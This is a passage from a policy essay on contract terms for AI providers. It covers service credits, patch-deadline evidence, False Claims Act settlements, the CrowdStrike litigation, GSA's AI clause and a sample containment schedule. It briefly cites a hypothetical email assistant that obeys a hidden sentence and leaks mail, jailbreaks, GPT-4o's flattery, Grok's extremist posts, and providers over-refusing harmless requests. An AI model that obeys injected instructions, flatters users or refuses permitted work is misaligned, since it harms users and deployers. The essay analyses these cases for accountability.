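A flat credit gives the provider a reason to hurry only until the deadline. If the provider owes $5,000 for missing a 24-hour deadline, it owes the same amount whether it takes 25 hours or three weeks. A credit that grows each day keeps up the pressure for longer, but contracts often limit the total for a month. If the credit is a tenth of the fee per day and the limit is two tenths, the credit stops growing after the second day.

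Dunne's sample termination right has the same weakness, because it requires failures in at least three separate months. A single flaw that stays open for three weeks counts as a failure in only one or two.

Some long contracts let a vendor earn credits back by performing well for a set period after missing a target. This gives the vendor a reason to improve, and it suits a service level that varies from month to month. It works poorly for rare, serious flaws, because a provider that left a mailbox leak open for a week could recover its money after a few quiet months.

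A holdback still gives the provider a reason to act after the deadline has passed. If the deployer withholds $10,000 of each monthly fee until a tester confirms that the flaw is contained, a five-month delay leaves $50,000 unpaid. The contract could also let the deployer terminate after seven days without containment, which would put $600,000 of yearly revenue at risk. The provider will believe that threat only if the deployer can leave. Switching would take weeks of testing unless the deployer has already tested its product on another company's model.

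Dunne noted that in a long contract, having the vendor promptly analyse the cause of a failure and take steps to prevent a repeat can matter as much to the customer as money, or more.

### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

Most of the evidence concerns disclosure. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined records from CERT/CC, a US centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors, with records from the public database SecurityFocus. They estimated that publication of a flaw made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment.

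To illustrate the effect with an invented baseline, if a vendor had a 2 percent chance of releasing the patch on any given day, half of all patches would appear within about 34 days. At 2.37 times that chance, half would appear within about 14 days. An earlier conference version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), estimated that immediate publication of a flaw brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

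Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects patched faster than closed-source vendors. Flaws that CERT/CC had not handled took longer to patch. The 2006 paper suggested that the centre's closer contacts with vendors and the value of its analysis might explain this, so a competent intermediary may speed up repairs even without a threat.

These findings come from observation, not an experiment. Researchers choose when to publish, and they may publish sooner when a vendor ignores them, which would make publication look less effective than it is. They may also publish when they know a patch is nearly ready, which would make it look more effective. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the survival of unpatched flaws from 2001 to 2003 in the same team's data and questioned the common belief that publication speeds up repairs. Such a plot doesn't adjust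 for differences between the flaws, as a statistical model can. But if the result depends on that adjustment, it deserves less confidence than a single large multiplier suggests.

The study also measured the effect of publication itself, but a deadline works mainly because vendors expect publication. The best-known record of how vendors respond to such deadlines comes from Google's Project Zero. In a review published in February 2022, the team counted 376 flaws it had reported under its 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021. Vendors had fixed 351 (93.4 percent) and declined to fix 14. Repairs took an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Only one flaw missed its deadline in 2021, though 14 percent needed a 14-day grace period.

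Project Zero had no comparison group of flaws reported without a deadline, so its record cannot show how many vendors would have met 90 days anyway. Repairs also got faster while the deadline stayed at 90 days, so something else must explain much of the improvement. Vendors may have become better at releasing patches, or they may have learned that the team really would publish flaws at the deadline.

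US federal agencies install patches rather than write them, but their repair times allow a comparison between flaws with and without deadlines. CISA reported in 2023 that agencies fixed flaws on its list of exploited vulnerabilities, which have deadlines, an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on systems exposed to the internet. Agencies might have hurried without a deadline, because attackers were already using the listed flaws.

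In 2024 the security-ratings firm Bitsight compared agencies bound by CISA's deadlines with organisations for which the deadlines were voluntary, and found that the agencies met them more often. Across all the organisations, most repairs still came late. CISA did not penalise agencies that missed the earlier deadlines, so a public list and a duty to report progress seem to have had some effect on their own.

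Pressure from other vendors may matter as much as enforcement. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) studied flaws that several vendors shared and found evidence that a vendor's patching time depends on rivals with the same flaw and on companies in other markets that have it. One plausible reason is that the first vendor to release a patch also reveals the flaw in the others' products. The same jailbreak often works on models from several AI providers, but a provider that blocks it on its own servers reveals much less, so the pressure on its competitors is probably weaker.

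*Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005) found that a vendor's share price fell about 0.6 percent when a flaw became public. For a company worth $100 billion, that would be a loss of $600 million, or 120,000 times the $5,000 credit. The effect is probably smaller today because investors have grown used to frequent announcements.

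### Do penalties work?

There is little good evidence on whether service credits speed up repairs in IT contracts. Contracts and support records are usually private, and customers that negotiate strong penalties probably also supervise their vendors more closely, so a simple comparison would attribute the effect of supervision to the penalties. Jahyun Goo and colleagues surveyed IT executives in South Korea for a 2009 article and found that detailed service-level agreements were associated with more trust and commitment between customer and vendor. This is a reason not to treat a strict contract as a sign of hostility, but the survey recorded executives' views of the relationship, not repair times.

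Researchers know more about how vendors respond to targets with a threshold. Call centres are the best-studied case because their phone systems record every wait. A typical contract requires the centre to answer 80 percent of calls within 20 seconds. In a 2008 paper on the perils of service-level agreements, Joseph Milner and Tava Olsen described a centre that served both contract customers and others. It gave the contract customers priority only when the lines were quiet, when they needed it least.

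Milner and Olsen showed mathematically that this was rational. The contract measured only the share of calls answered in time, which the centre could raise most cheaply in quiet periods to make up for long waits at busy times. Once a caller had waited 21 seconds, the call counted as a failure whether the centre answered it then or 20 minutes later, so the centre gained nothing by hurrying.

A provider with a similar target for flaws would have the same incentive. Suppose it must contain 90 percent of top-level flaws within 24 hours and has ten in a year. It can meet the target by containing the nine easiest on time and neglecting the tenth, which may be the most dangerous. Milner and Olsen recommended adding a term that grows with the square of the delay. A nine-day delay would then count 81 times as much as a one-day delay, and the provider could not offset it with a few quick successes.

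A cluster of results just inside a deadline can reflect faster work as well as cheating. England required its hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours, and researchers found a sharp peak in departures just before the limit. Some hospitals were surely moving patients just to meet the target. Yet the economist Jonathan Gruber and colleagues estimated that the target reduced deaths among the patients it affected by about 14 percent, apparently because it made hospitals act sooner. Even a crude deadline can help if the action it requires is useful in itself.

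Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that when someone has several tasks and only some are easy to measure, strong rewards for the measurable ones draw effort away from the rest. A provider that owes a large penalty for each successful jailbreak but nothing for refusing harmless requests will refuse too much. Smaller penalties for both would probably serve the customer better than a large penalty for one.

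### Whether customers use their remedies

Public auditors have found that large customers often fail to write service levels properly or to enforce the ones they have. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office checked 21 cloud contracts at five departments against ten recommended practices, including measurable service levels, a method of measuring them and enforceable consequences for missing them. Only 7 of the 21 contracts followed all ten, and one followed none.

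In 2012, Britain's National Audit Office concluded that the Department for Work and Pensions had not sought adequate financial redress when Atos, its contractor for assessing disability claimants, underperformed. Service credits give a vendor little reason to improve if it expects the customer to waive them.

A case the following year shows the cost of not checking a vendor's records. The Ministry of Justice had hired G4S and Serco to fit and monitor electronic tags on offenders. The companies billed the ministry for people they were no longer monitoring, some of whom were back in prison or dead. The ministry paid these bills for years and noticed the problem only while preparing new contracts. G4S later repaid about £109 million and Serco £68.5 million.

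These customers had lawyers, contract managers and outside auditors, which a small deployer lacks. For $5,000, collecting evidence and arguing may not be worth an employee's time. A contract can remove much of this burden by requiring the provider to calculate each credit and apply it to the next bill without waiting for a claim. An audit right is still useful because the provider then decides what it owes.

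### False promises to the US government

Private customers can sue for breach of contract, but the US government has a stronger remedy in the False Claims Act. A contractor that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30 percent of the recovery.

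Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) counts fifteen cybersecurity settlements since October 2021, when the Justice Department began an initiative to pursue such cases. Nine of them came in fiscal year 2025 and brought in more than $52 million. That is under 1 percent of the $6.8 billion the department recovered under the Act that year, but the cybersecurity total more than tripled in each of the last two years. The table lists some of the larger settlements and the latest ones.

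| Contractor | Settlement | Government's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Health Net and its parent Centene, 2025 | $11,253,400 | Late repair of security flaws and false yearly certifications, 2015 to 2018 |
| Illumina, 2025 | $9.8 million | Poor cybersecurity in genetic sequencing systems, 2016 to 2023 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing, 2025 | $8.4 million | Failure to meet security requirements in defence contracts, 2015 to 2021 |
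| LOGZONE, June 2026 | $507,144 | Failure to meet security requirements in Navy contracts |
| Honeywell Aerospace, September 2026 | $2,042,519 | Missing security controls on one network, 2020 to 2023 |

The case closest to a response-time obligation involved Health Net, which ran health insurance services for military families. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the government alleged that the company had failed to scan for known vulnerabilities and fix them in the time required by its security plan and its own response times. It also alleged that Health Net ignored warnings from auditors and falsely certified compliance with at least seven security controls. The government argued that the company's bills were false whether or not anyone stole data. Health Net and its parent company, Centene, denied the allegations and said that no data was lost.

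Health Net had chosen those response times itself. They created a legal risk because they were part of the security plan its contract relied on, and because the company certified every year that its controls were working. An AI provider selling to a US agency on similar terms could face the same claim if it promised containment within 24 hours, routinely took a week and kept certifying compliance.

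Under its agreement, Health Net paid exactly twice the amount classed as restitution. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Honeywell Settlement Agreement* (2026) sets restitution at $972,628, and Honeywell paid about 2.1 times that in total. Contractors that settle thus pay much more than the government's estimated loss, while service credits almost never require this. Still, $2 million is small for a company of Honeywell's size.

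Enforcement is also slow. Health Net settled almost seven years after its alleged failures ended in March 2018. Nixon Peabody's *Honeywell settlement shows FCA risk for NIST 800-171 gaps* (2026) explains that a former employee began the Honeywell case in 2022, and that the government joined only the cybersecurity part in August 2026. She received $375,823, or about 18 percent of the settlement, and the agreement did not establish that Honeywell was liable. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M* describes conduct from before Nightwing acquired the business, so a buyer can have to pay for promises the previous owner broke.

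Most of these cases concerned the security of contractors' own systems. The Illumina case, which Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims with PE Firm and Government Contractors* describes, concerned products sold to government agencies, so it is the nearest precedent for a claim about a flawed AI product. The government alleged that Illumina had not built security into the design of the software in its machines. Mayer Brown points out that the whistleblower sued although there had been no data breach.

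The U.S. Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* describes the latest smaller case and shows that the department also pursues modest sums. But the False Claims Act punishes false statements, not slow repairs. Brenna Jenny, a senior department official, said that the cybersecurity cases are "not about data breaches" but concern misrepresentations. A provider that promises nothing specific is therefore safer than one that promises a 24-hour response and misses the deadline. The threat of a lawsuit makes written deadlines more credible, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to write "we aim to" instead of making a firm commitment.

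### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The 2024 CrowdStrike outage is the leading test of whether a liability cap holds after a major failure. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, the faulty file crashed 37,000 of Delta Air Lines' computers and disrupted travel for 1.3 million customers. Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reports that Delta put its losses at $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer said the company's liability should be less than $10 million. If he is right, Delta would recover less than 2 percent of its claimed losses.

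The gap comes mostly from the contract. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that the companies' June 2022 agreement limits CrowdStrike's liability and excludes consequential damages. Delta needs a claim that those terms don't limit, and many courts will not let a contract protect a company from liability for gross negligence. In Georgia, where Delta sued, gross negligence means failing to take even slight care. Delta argues that CrowdStrike released the file with almost no testing and without sending it to a few machines first. CrowdStrike denies gross negligence and blames the airline's slow recovery on Delta's old computer systems and refusal of help.

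On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let part of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike continue. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that Delta can pursue much of the suit and try to prove gross negligence. A computer trespass claim also survived. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* stresses that the judge rejected Delta's most serious allegations, including product liability and deceptive practices, and says the ruling suggests that the contract will cap any damages.

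Both accounts are compatible, because at that stage a Georgia judge can dismiss a claim only if the plaintiff could not possibly win it. The ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, and it did not set aside the cap.

The parties were still exchanging evidence before trial, according to CrowdStrike's report to investors for the quarter ending April 30, 2026. By then nearly two years had passed since the outage, though CrowdStrike had published its technical cause within weeks. Passengers who sued over delayed and cancelled flights lost in June 2025, and an appeals court upheld the ruling on May 20, 2026, according to the same report. The trial judge had held that federal airline law barred their claims, so the decision is a poor guide to what bystanders could claim from an AI provider.

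The outage has still been costly for CrowdStrike. In that quarter alone, it spent $18.1 million after insurance on legal fees and related expenses, and its net income was $27.8 million. It also gave customers special packages and has offered settlements to some customers, but the settlement amounts are immaterial to its accounts and its insurance covers all of them. Insurance helps ensure that customers get paid, but it weakens the incentive damages are meant to create, unless the insurer raises premiums or demands better testing.

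Some customers may have recovered more than their software contracts suggest. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that an insurer for United Airlines told a court that third parties had already fully compensated the airline. The insurer had an interest in making this claim because it was arguing that it owed United nothing.

### Faults that both sides can see

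Liability caps and flat credits have the same effects for an AI service as for any other. Customers that fail to claim credits for ordinary outages will probably claim even fewer for model flaws, which are harder to prove.

Evidence about disclosure is harder to apply to AI models. Project Zero's researchers can confirm that a vendor has fixed a flaw by running the same attack again and seeing it fail. If a researcher published the hidden sentence that makes an email assistant leak mail, the provider would have a strong reason to respond, but publication might only speed up a narrow repair that blocks that sentence without fixing the flaw.

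When a fault appears only in averages, outsiders may have nothing to publish. Customers who suspected that Claude had become worse in August 2025 could not point to one reproducible failure, and ordinary users of a biased hiring model never see the other applicants. Outsiders can apply pressure only if someone measures the failure rate and persuades others that the test was fair. Service credits require the same, because a provider won't refund a month's fee over a drop in quality that its own figures do not show.

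In the CrowdStrike case, nobody doubted that the file had crashed Delta's computers, but the companies still disagreed about how careful CrowdStrike had been and how much of the delay Delta had caused. An AI provider could dispute those points and also whether the model had a flaw, whether the deployer's instructions caused it, and whether the failure rate was above the agreed limit.

False Claims Act cases avoid part of this problem because they depend on a company's promises, records and certifications. The government did not have to prove that a hacker exploited any particular weakness in Health Net's network. Private contracts can use the same approach by tying remedies to acts that leave a record, such as sending a warning or switching off a feature. The timing of these acts is much easier to establish than the time at which a model stopped being unsafe.

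A deployer can check some of these acts itself. For the email assistant, it could send a test message with the hidden sentence to a dummy mailbox every hour and record whether the assistant tries to forward anything. If the provider has blocked outgoing mail, the attempts stop at once, so both sides know to within an hour when the flaw was contained. An agreed credit for each further day could then apply automatically. A repair to the model can't be checked this simply, so the deployer could instead withhold part of the fee until the measured rate falls below the agreed limit.

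## Should providers owe bounded times to their customers?

An automatic credit for each day a leak goes unfixed helps a deployer only if the provider has agreed to pay it. Most deployers accept a provider's standard terms, which cover outages in some detail but hardly mention flaws in the model's behavior.

### What the standard terms cover

Under their 2025 terms, OpenAI promised 99.9 percent uptime to customers who bought reserved capacity, and Microsoft promised the same for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service. Anthropic set a target of 99.5 percent for customers who paid for priority. Over a 30-day month, 99.9 percent allows 43 minutes of downtime and 99.5 percent allows 3.6 hours. Google had a similar agreement for its Gemini models on Google Cloud. Providers revise these terms often.

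Service-level agreements typically count a request as failed when the server returns an error. If an email assistant forwards a user's mailbox to a stranger, the server has still returned a valid response, so the request counts as successful.

Support plans set times too. Google's premium cloud plan promised a first response to the most urgent cases within 15 minutes, and Microsoft's standard Azure plan promised one within an hour. These times cover only the first response, not a fix.

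The terms promised much less about the model's behaviour. Anthropic supplied its commercial service "as is" and did not warrant that outputs would be accurate. OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation in all material respects, but did not warrant accuracy either. The deployer in the mailbox case could argue that an assistant that obeys strangers does not match its documentation, but that argument gets weaker the more openly the documentation discloses the problem. All four companies generally capped their liability at about a year's fees.

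Between September and December 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised, with conditions, to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over a model's output. None of them could guarantee that a model would never copy protected text, but they took on the risk anyway, probably because corporate buyers were nervous and a competitor had just made the same promise. So a model's unpredictability does not by itself stop a provider from making a firm promise about what happens after the model produces a bad output.

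### What advisers tell buyers to request

Advice to buyers focuses on changes to the model. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) told government contractors to build in a right to advance notice of any model change that could affect outputs. It also told them to record the configuration and safeguards in place during the work, because they may later have to show what they deployed and when.

Customers cannot tell from notice alone whether the replacement works. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advised buyers to ask for a period in which they can run the same cases through both the old model and its successor. Buyers should compare acceptable answers, failed tasks, delay and the cost of each completed task early enough to reject a replacement that fails.

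In an example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, giving them 61 days' notice. OpenAI had scheduled the shutdown of its Evals service, which customers use to test models, for the same day. A team that had built its tests on that service would have to rebuild them in the same weeks it needed them to evaluate a replacement model.

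These are sensible terms for planned changes, but a deployer whose product is leaking mail needs its notice in hours.

### The US government's clause

The best-documented attempt to write response times into AI contracts is a draft clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other US agencies order from. The GSA released it on March 6, 2026, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) called it the most comprehensive attempt so far to define what contractors owe when they use AI on federal work.

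The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), set these times:

- Within 72 hours of discovering a confirmed or suspected security incident, the contractor had to notify the government, and then send daily updates until the incident was over.
- Within seven days of identifying a change that materially increased bias, weakened safeguards or made outputs less truthful, it had to describe the change, its purpose and its known drawbacks.
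- Before replacing a model, it had to use reasonable effort to give the government access to the new one alongside the old, for 30 days if the new version was major and 15 if it was minor.
- At least 30 days before adding a new AI provider, or materially changing an existing one, it had to say so in writing.

The incident notice had to include a "timeline for full resolution", as far as the contractor knew it. The contractor chose that timeline, and GSA set no limit on it. A contractor could have given a timeline of eight months and still complied, as long as it sent daily updates.

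The notices also left a gap. The draft took its definition of "incident" from federal security law, which covers events, such as a leaked mailbox, that endanger information or systems or that break the law or security policy. The seven-day notice covered some flaws that were not incidents, but only if a change to the service caused them. A contractor who learned from a researcher that its assistant had obeyed hidden instructions since its first release might have owed no notice until an attack was under way or imminent, because no change had caused the flaw.

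One term could even have discouraged containment. It barred the system from refusing requests because of the provider's "discretionary policies". A provider that tightened a filter in response to a jailbreak would also have blocked some lawful requests, and the government could have treated each of those refusals as a breach.

In June GSA published a much narrower draft. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the draft applied only where a language model processed government data and exempted models built into common commercial products such as word processors. If the government ended a contract because a model broke the "unbiased AI principles", which included truthfulness, the contractor would owe the cost of removing the system only if it had received written notice of the problem and failed to fix it. This is the closest GSA came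 to requiring repairs, and it did not cover leaks. The draft kept the 72-hour incident notice, according to PubKGroup.

The June draft also divided the supply chain into four roles, each with its own flow-down clause: the company that develops a model, the one that hosts it, the one that adapts it for a particular use and the one that delivers the finished product. In *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out that these duties would reach companies that might not be party to the government's contract.

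Much of the industry's criticism concerned the clause's reach and politics. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the flow-down to developers of open-weight models unworkable. Such a developer may not know that a contractor has downloaded its model. Some also complained about the notice times. GovWin IQ warned that small firms might struggle to report changes when their vendors update models often.

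GSA issued its final text at the end of September as a deviation, which lets an agency use a rule before formal rulemaking. The text took effect on October 19, 2026. The table compares the final text with the March draft, using Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*; Zava; and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

| Term | March draft | Final text |
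|---|---|---|
| Notice within 72 hours | Confirmed or suspected security incident | Material violation of the clause |
| Notice within 7 days | Change that weakens safeguards, raises bias or lowers performance or truthfulness | The same |
| Access to a new version beside the old | 30 days if major, 15 if minor, with reasonable effort | The same |
| Retirement decided by an outside provider | No separate rule | Contractor passes on the notice within 5 business days |
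| Truthfulness | Commercial efforts to ensure that the system is truthful | Reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy |
| Suspension by the government | Until performance issues are resolved | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | At most 25 percent of the affected order |
| Deadline for repair | None | None reported |

Neither Will nor Zava mentions a repair deadline in the final text. The US government has more purchasing power than almost any other customer, yet it seems to have obtained only notification deadlines and a right to stop using the product. This does not show that repair deadlines for models are impractical, because GSA never asked for one. The March draft already lacked a repair deadline before the industry had commented, so GSA did not drop it under pressure.

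The right to suspend use at any time is valuable because the agency can limit the harm it suffers without proving a flaw or waiting for the contractor to confirm one. But the agency must first know about the flaw, and the seven-day notice period starts only when the contractor identifies the change. Anthropic published its notice about two Claude serving bugs on or about September 9, 2025. Under a seven-day rule, the company would have been on time if it had identified the first bug on September 2, four weeks after the bug began to degrade Claude's answers.

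The cap limits what a slow contractor can lose. If an agency places a $2 million order and then spends $800,000 removing the system, it can recover at most $500,000, and only after terminating the contract for cause. A contractor that is three weeks late but keeps the contract owes nothing under this term.

Reactions to the final text were mostly relieved. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most of the "unbiased AI principles" with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, still saw terms that could keep companies out of the federal market. The notice period stayed at seven days through two rounds of comments, which suggests that contractors can accept it. The clause has been in force for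 less than two months, so nobody yet knows how well they will comply.

### The argument for a duty

The case for requiring providers to promise response times to customers rests on four claims:

1. Customers cannot repair a hosted model.
2. Providers can contain most harm within a time they can know in advance.
3. Standard terms leave the cost of delay with customers, many of whom are too small to negotiate.
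4. A promised time changes what a provider does, or at least moves part of the loss to it.

Deciding who ought to bear the loss requires a principle in addition to these claims. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a well-known one, that a loss should generally fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply.

Some invented figures illustrate the principle. Keeping one engineer on duty at every hour takes about five employees, because a week has 168 hours and people take holidays. Keeping two on duty would take ten, who would cost $3 million a year at $300,000 each. Suppose that without a promise from the provider, each of its 1,000 deployers spends $60,000 a year keeping another company's model tested and ready, for a total of $60 million. The provider's team would have to cost more than 20 times as much before it was cheaper to leave the precaution to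 customers.

The comparison supports deadlines only for work the provider can do cheaply, such as reading reports, sending warnings and switching features off, and not for retraining a model, which nobody can do cheaply or finish by a predictable date.

### Leaving for another provider

Opponents of such a duty can reply that customers who dislike slow responses can already switch to another provider, and that fear of losing them makes providers respond quickly even without a contract term requiring it.

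Some customers need little more than a warning from their provider. A large deployer, for example, may already send its requests through software that can switch between several companies' models within minutes.

Most deployers would find it much harder to switch quickly. They have written their instructions for one model and tested their product on it, and repeating those tests on another model takes time. A firm that skips the tests to escape a leak may introduce a flaw it doesn't know about, and the other company's model may share the original flaw. During the suspension of Claude Fable 5, customers with no tested substitute had to choose between an untested one and a broken product.

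Customers also cannot easily compare providers' response times before they buy. Providers report uptime on public status pages, but none publishes how long it takes to contain flaws reported by deployers. Without that record, customers can leave a provider for being slow only after they have been harmed and have found out why.

Customers can still limit some of the harm. The office-software firm can switch off outgoing mail in its own product without the provider's help if it learns of the leak. A warning is often what a deployer most needs from its provider, and it is also the easiest thing to promise.

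### Hurried repairs and needless shutdowns

A repair deadline risks producing narrow, hurried patches, which is a good objection to it but not to a containment deadline. For example, if an attacker's prompts make a model leak data by email, switching off outgoing mail stops the leak however the prompts are worded.

However, containment deadlines also have a drawback. A provider that is penalized for acting late but not for overreacting will switch features off whenever it has a doubt, and honest customers will lose them needlessly.

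The earlier comparison of patching and waiting helps estimate how many false alarms are tolerable. Containing the more harmful email flaw prevented $1,900 of harm an hour and cost $300 an hour in lost use. Over the 120 hours that a tested repair took, containment saved 120 × (1,900 − 300) = $192,000. If the provider needs 24 hours to recognise a false alarm, each one costs customers $7,200 in lost use. Containment would therefore still save money overall with up to 26 false alarms for every real flaw.

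That ratio falls sharply if customers depend heavily on the feature. If losing outgoing mail cost $1,800 an hour, containment would save only $12,000 on the real flaw, and a single false alarm would cost $43,200. A contract can address this by letting the provider contain a flaw for one deployer at a time, where that is technically possible, and by limiting the refund so that shutting down the whole service is never cheaper than investigating.

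### Who pays for the promise

Providers will pass the cost of a promise on to customers. Suppose each of the 1,000 deployers pays $50,000 a month, and the provider misses two top-level deadlines a year, owing every deployer a $5,000 credit for each miss. The credits come to $10,000 per deployer, or 1.7 percent of its annual fee. Paying the ten engineers adds $3,000 per deployer, or 0.5 percent. If the provider raises its prices by the full 2.2 percent, the average deployer gets 1.7 percent back as credits and bears a net cost of 0.5 percent.

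But a fee based on average losses makes low-risk customers subsidize high-risk ones. A clinic and a recipe website might pay the same fee and face very different losses from the same flaw. If every customer could recover its full loss, the website's fee would help cover the clinic's risk. Credits proportional to the fee keep this subsidy small, and a clinic that needs more can negotiate a higher cap or buy insurance.

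Someone sceptical of mandatory terms can press the point further: if customers valued fast containment at more than half a percent of the fee, some provider would already be selling it. The copyright promises of 2023 show that providers do compete on terms when buyers care enough. There are at least three explanations for why they have not done so here:

- Customers may not value the promise, in which case requiring it would waste money.
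- Customers may value it but have no way to judge it, because no provider publishes its record.
- The first provider to offer it may fear attracting the customers with the riskiest uses, who would claim most often.

Publishing response times would solve the second problem. Solving the third would require all providers to act together, under a common standard or a law. No public evidence shows which explanation is right, and the case for making the duty compulsory depends heavily on the answer. In the meantime, buyers who can negotiate their contracts can seek bounded response times there.

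A provider that builds an off switch and a night team for its largest customer can protect everyone else at almost no extra cost, because one change on its servers reaches them all. Most of the expense is fixed, so refusing small deployers the same response times would save the provider little besides the credits it would owe them for missed deadlines. A large customer's contract may even protect small customers by accident, unless the provider contains the flaw for that customer alone.

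### What a promised time changes

There is little evidence that service credits change a vendor's behaviour. They can still shift some of a customer's loss to the provider, but a credit of 10 percent of one month's fee covers very little of a large loss, so a provider that agrees to a 24-hour deadline on those terms takes on little liability.

Whatever the remedy, a deployer that can count on a warning within 24 hours can plan around it. The office-software firm could, for example, hold any message that the assistant tries to send to a new address for 24 hours. If the warning arrives on time, the firm can delete most of the stolen mail before it leaves. Without a bound on the warning time, the firm has no basis for choosing how long to hold the messages. The bound also lets the firm honestly promise its own customers a time.

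This benefit disappears if the provider often misses the deadline. Reports of how often it misses deadlines would help such a deployer more than a larger refund.

### Firms in the middle of the chain

Many companies that sell AI products have no model of their own. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected to the GSA draft, arguing that most contractors integrate or use models they do not control. A small integrator cannot dictate terms to OpenAI or Google, so if a customer demands containment within 24 hours, the integrator may make a promise it cannot keep.

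GSA handled this differently in each of its three versions. The March version made the contractor responsible for its provider's compliance, whatever the provider had agreed to. In June GSA tried to give every company in the chain its own duties. In the final text, a company's duties depend on whether it handles government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued for this approach over the summer: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

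The data rule gives a sensible result for response times. A hosted provider receives the government's prompts, so it counts as a subcontractor and the duties flow down to it. It also runs the model and can switch it off. When a contractor downloads an open-weight model, the developer receives no data and could not contain a problem on the contractor's machines. The contractor runs the model, so it should owe the response times.

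The rule cannot force a model provider to accept the flow-down. When the clause applies, it overrides a contractor's conflicting terms of service, including those that users accept with a click, but a provider that has not agreed to the flow-down can still enforce its own terms against the contractor. Crowell & Moring therefore advised contractors to check whether their agreements with model suppliers permit the flow-down or need renegotiating. A contractor whose provider refuses must find another provider or keep a duty that it cannot pass on.

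Integrators can buy the model through a large cloud company, which has more bargaining power with the provider than they do. They can also promise their customers only what they control, which is to pass on a provider's warning within a few hours and to switch off the affected feature in their own product.

Notice periods also add up along a supply chain. If a provider has seven days to warn an integrator, and the integrator then has seven days to warn its customer, the customer may not hear for 14 days. For a customer to be warned within 24 hours, the provider might have 16 hours, for example, and the integrator 8. The final GSA clause gives a contractor five business days to pass on an outside provider's retirement notice, which is harmless when the provider gives 61 days' notice but would be far too long for news of a leak.

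### A sample schedule

The times in the schedule below are illustrative. The time limit for acknowledgement starts when the provider receives the report. The limits for notice, containment and the repair plan start when the provider confirms the flaw or the triage period ends, whichever comes first. The limit for verification starts at each attempted repair.

| Duty | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
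|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Email assistant leaks mailboxes | Hiring model marks down one group | Wrong meeting dates above the agreed rate |
| Acknowledgement by a person | 4 hours, any day | 1 business day | 3 business days |
| End of triage, at the latest | 24 hours | 5 days | 10 days |
| Notice to affected deployers | 24 hours | 3 days | 14 days |
| Containment | 24 hours | 7 days | Not required, but the notice suggests a workaround |
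| Written repair plan | 7 days | 30 days | With the next scheduled update |
| Verification | 5 days | 14 days | Before the next scheduled update |

Acknowledgement has to be quick at the top level because it uses up triage time. If someone reads the report after four hours, only 20 of the 24 hours for triage remain for testing. The providers' published targets for responding to security reports are two to five business days, which the lower levels roughly match. Those targets are too slow for a mailbox leak. With a target of three business days, a report that arrives on the Friday evening before a Monday holiday could wait until Thursday.

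Triage takes longer at the lower levels because a bias takes longer to confirm than a leak. Until the provider decides, it works to the level the deployer proposed.

The 24-hour deadline for notice at Level 1 matches the deadline for the early warning that manufacturers owe European authorities when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability. The three days at Level 2 match GSA's 72 hours. At Level 3 the provider gets two weeks so that it can combine several small faults into one message, since customers warned of every small fault soon stop reading the warnings.

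The best support for a 24-hour limit on containment is that two companies have met it under pressure. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on the day it decided that the model's flattery needed action, and xAI silenced Grok within hours of noticing its extremist posts. Level 2 allows seven days because its harm is easier to undo. An employer that learns of a bias can reopen the rejections it has sent, at least for jobs it hasn't filled, but nobody can make a leaked mailbox private again. A flaw whose harm cannot be undone should generally move up a level.

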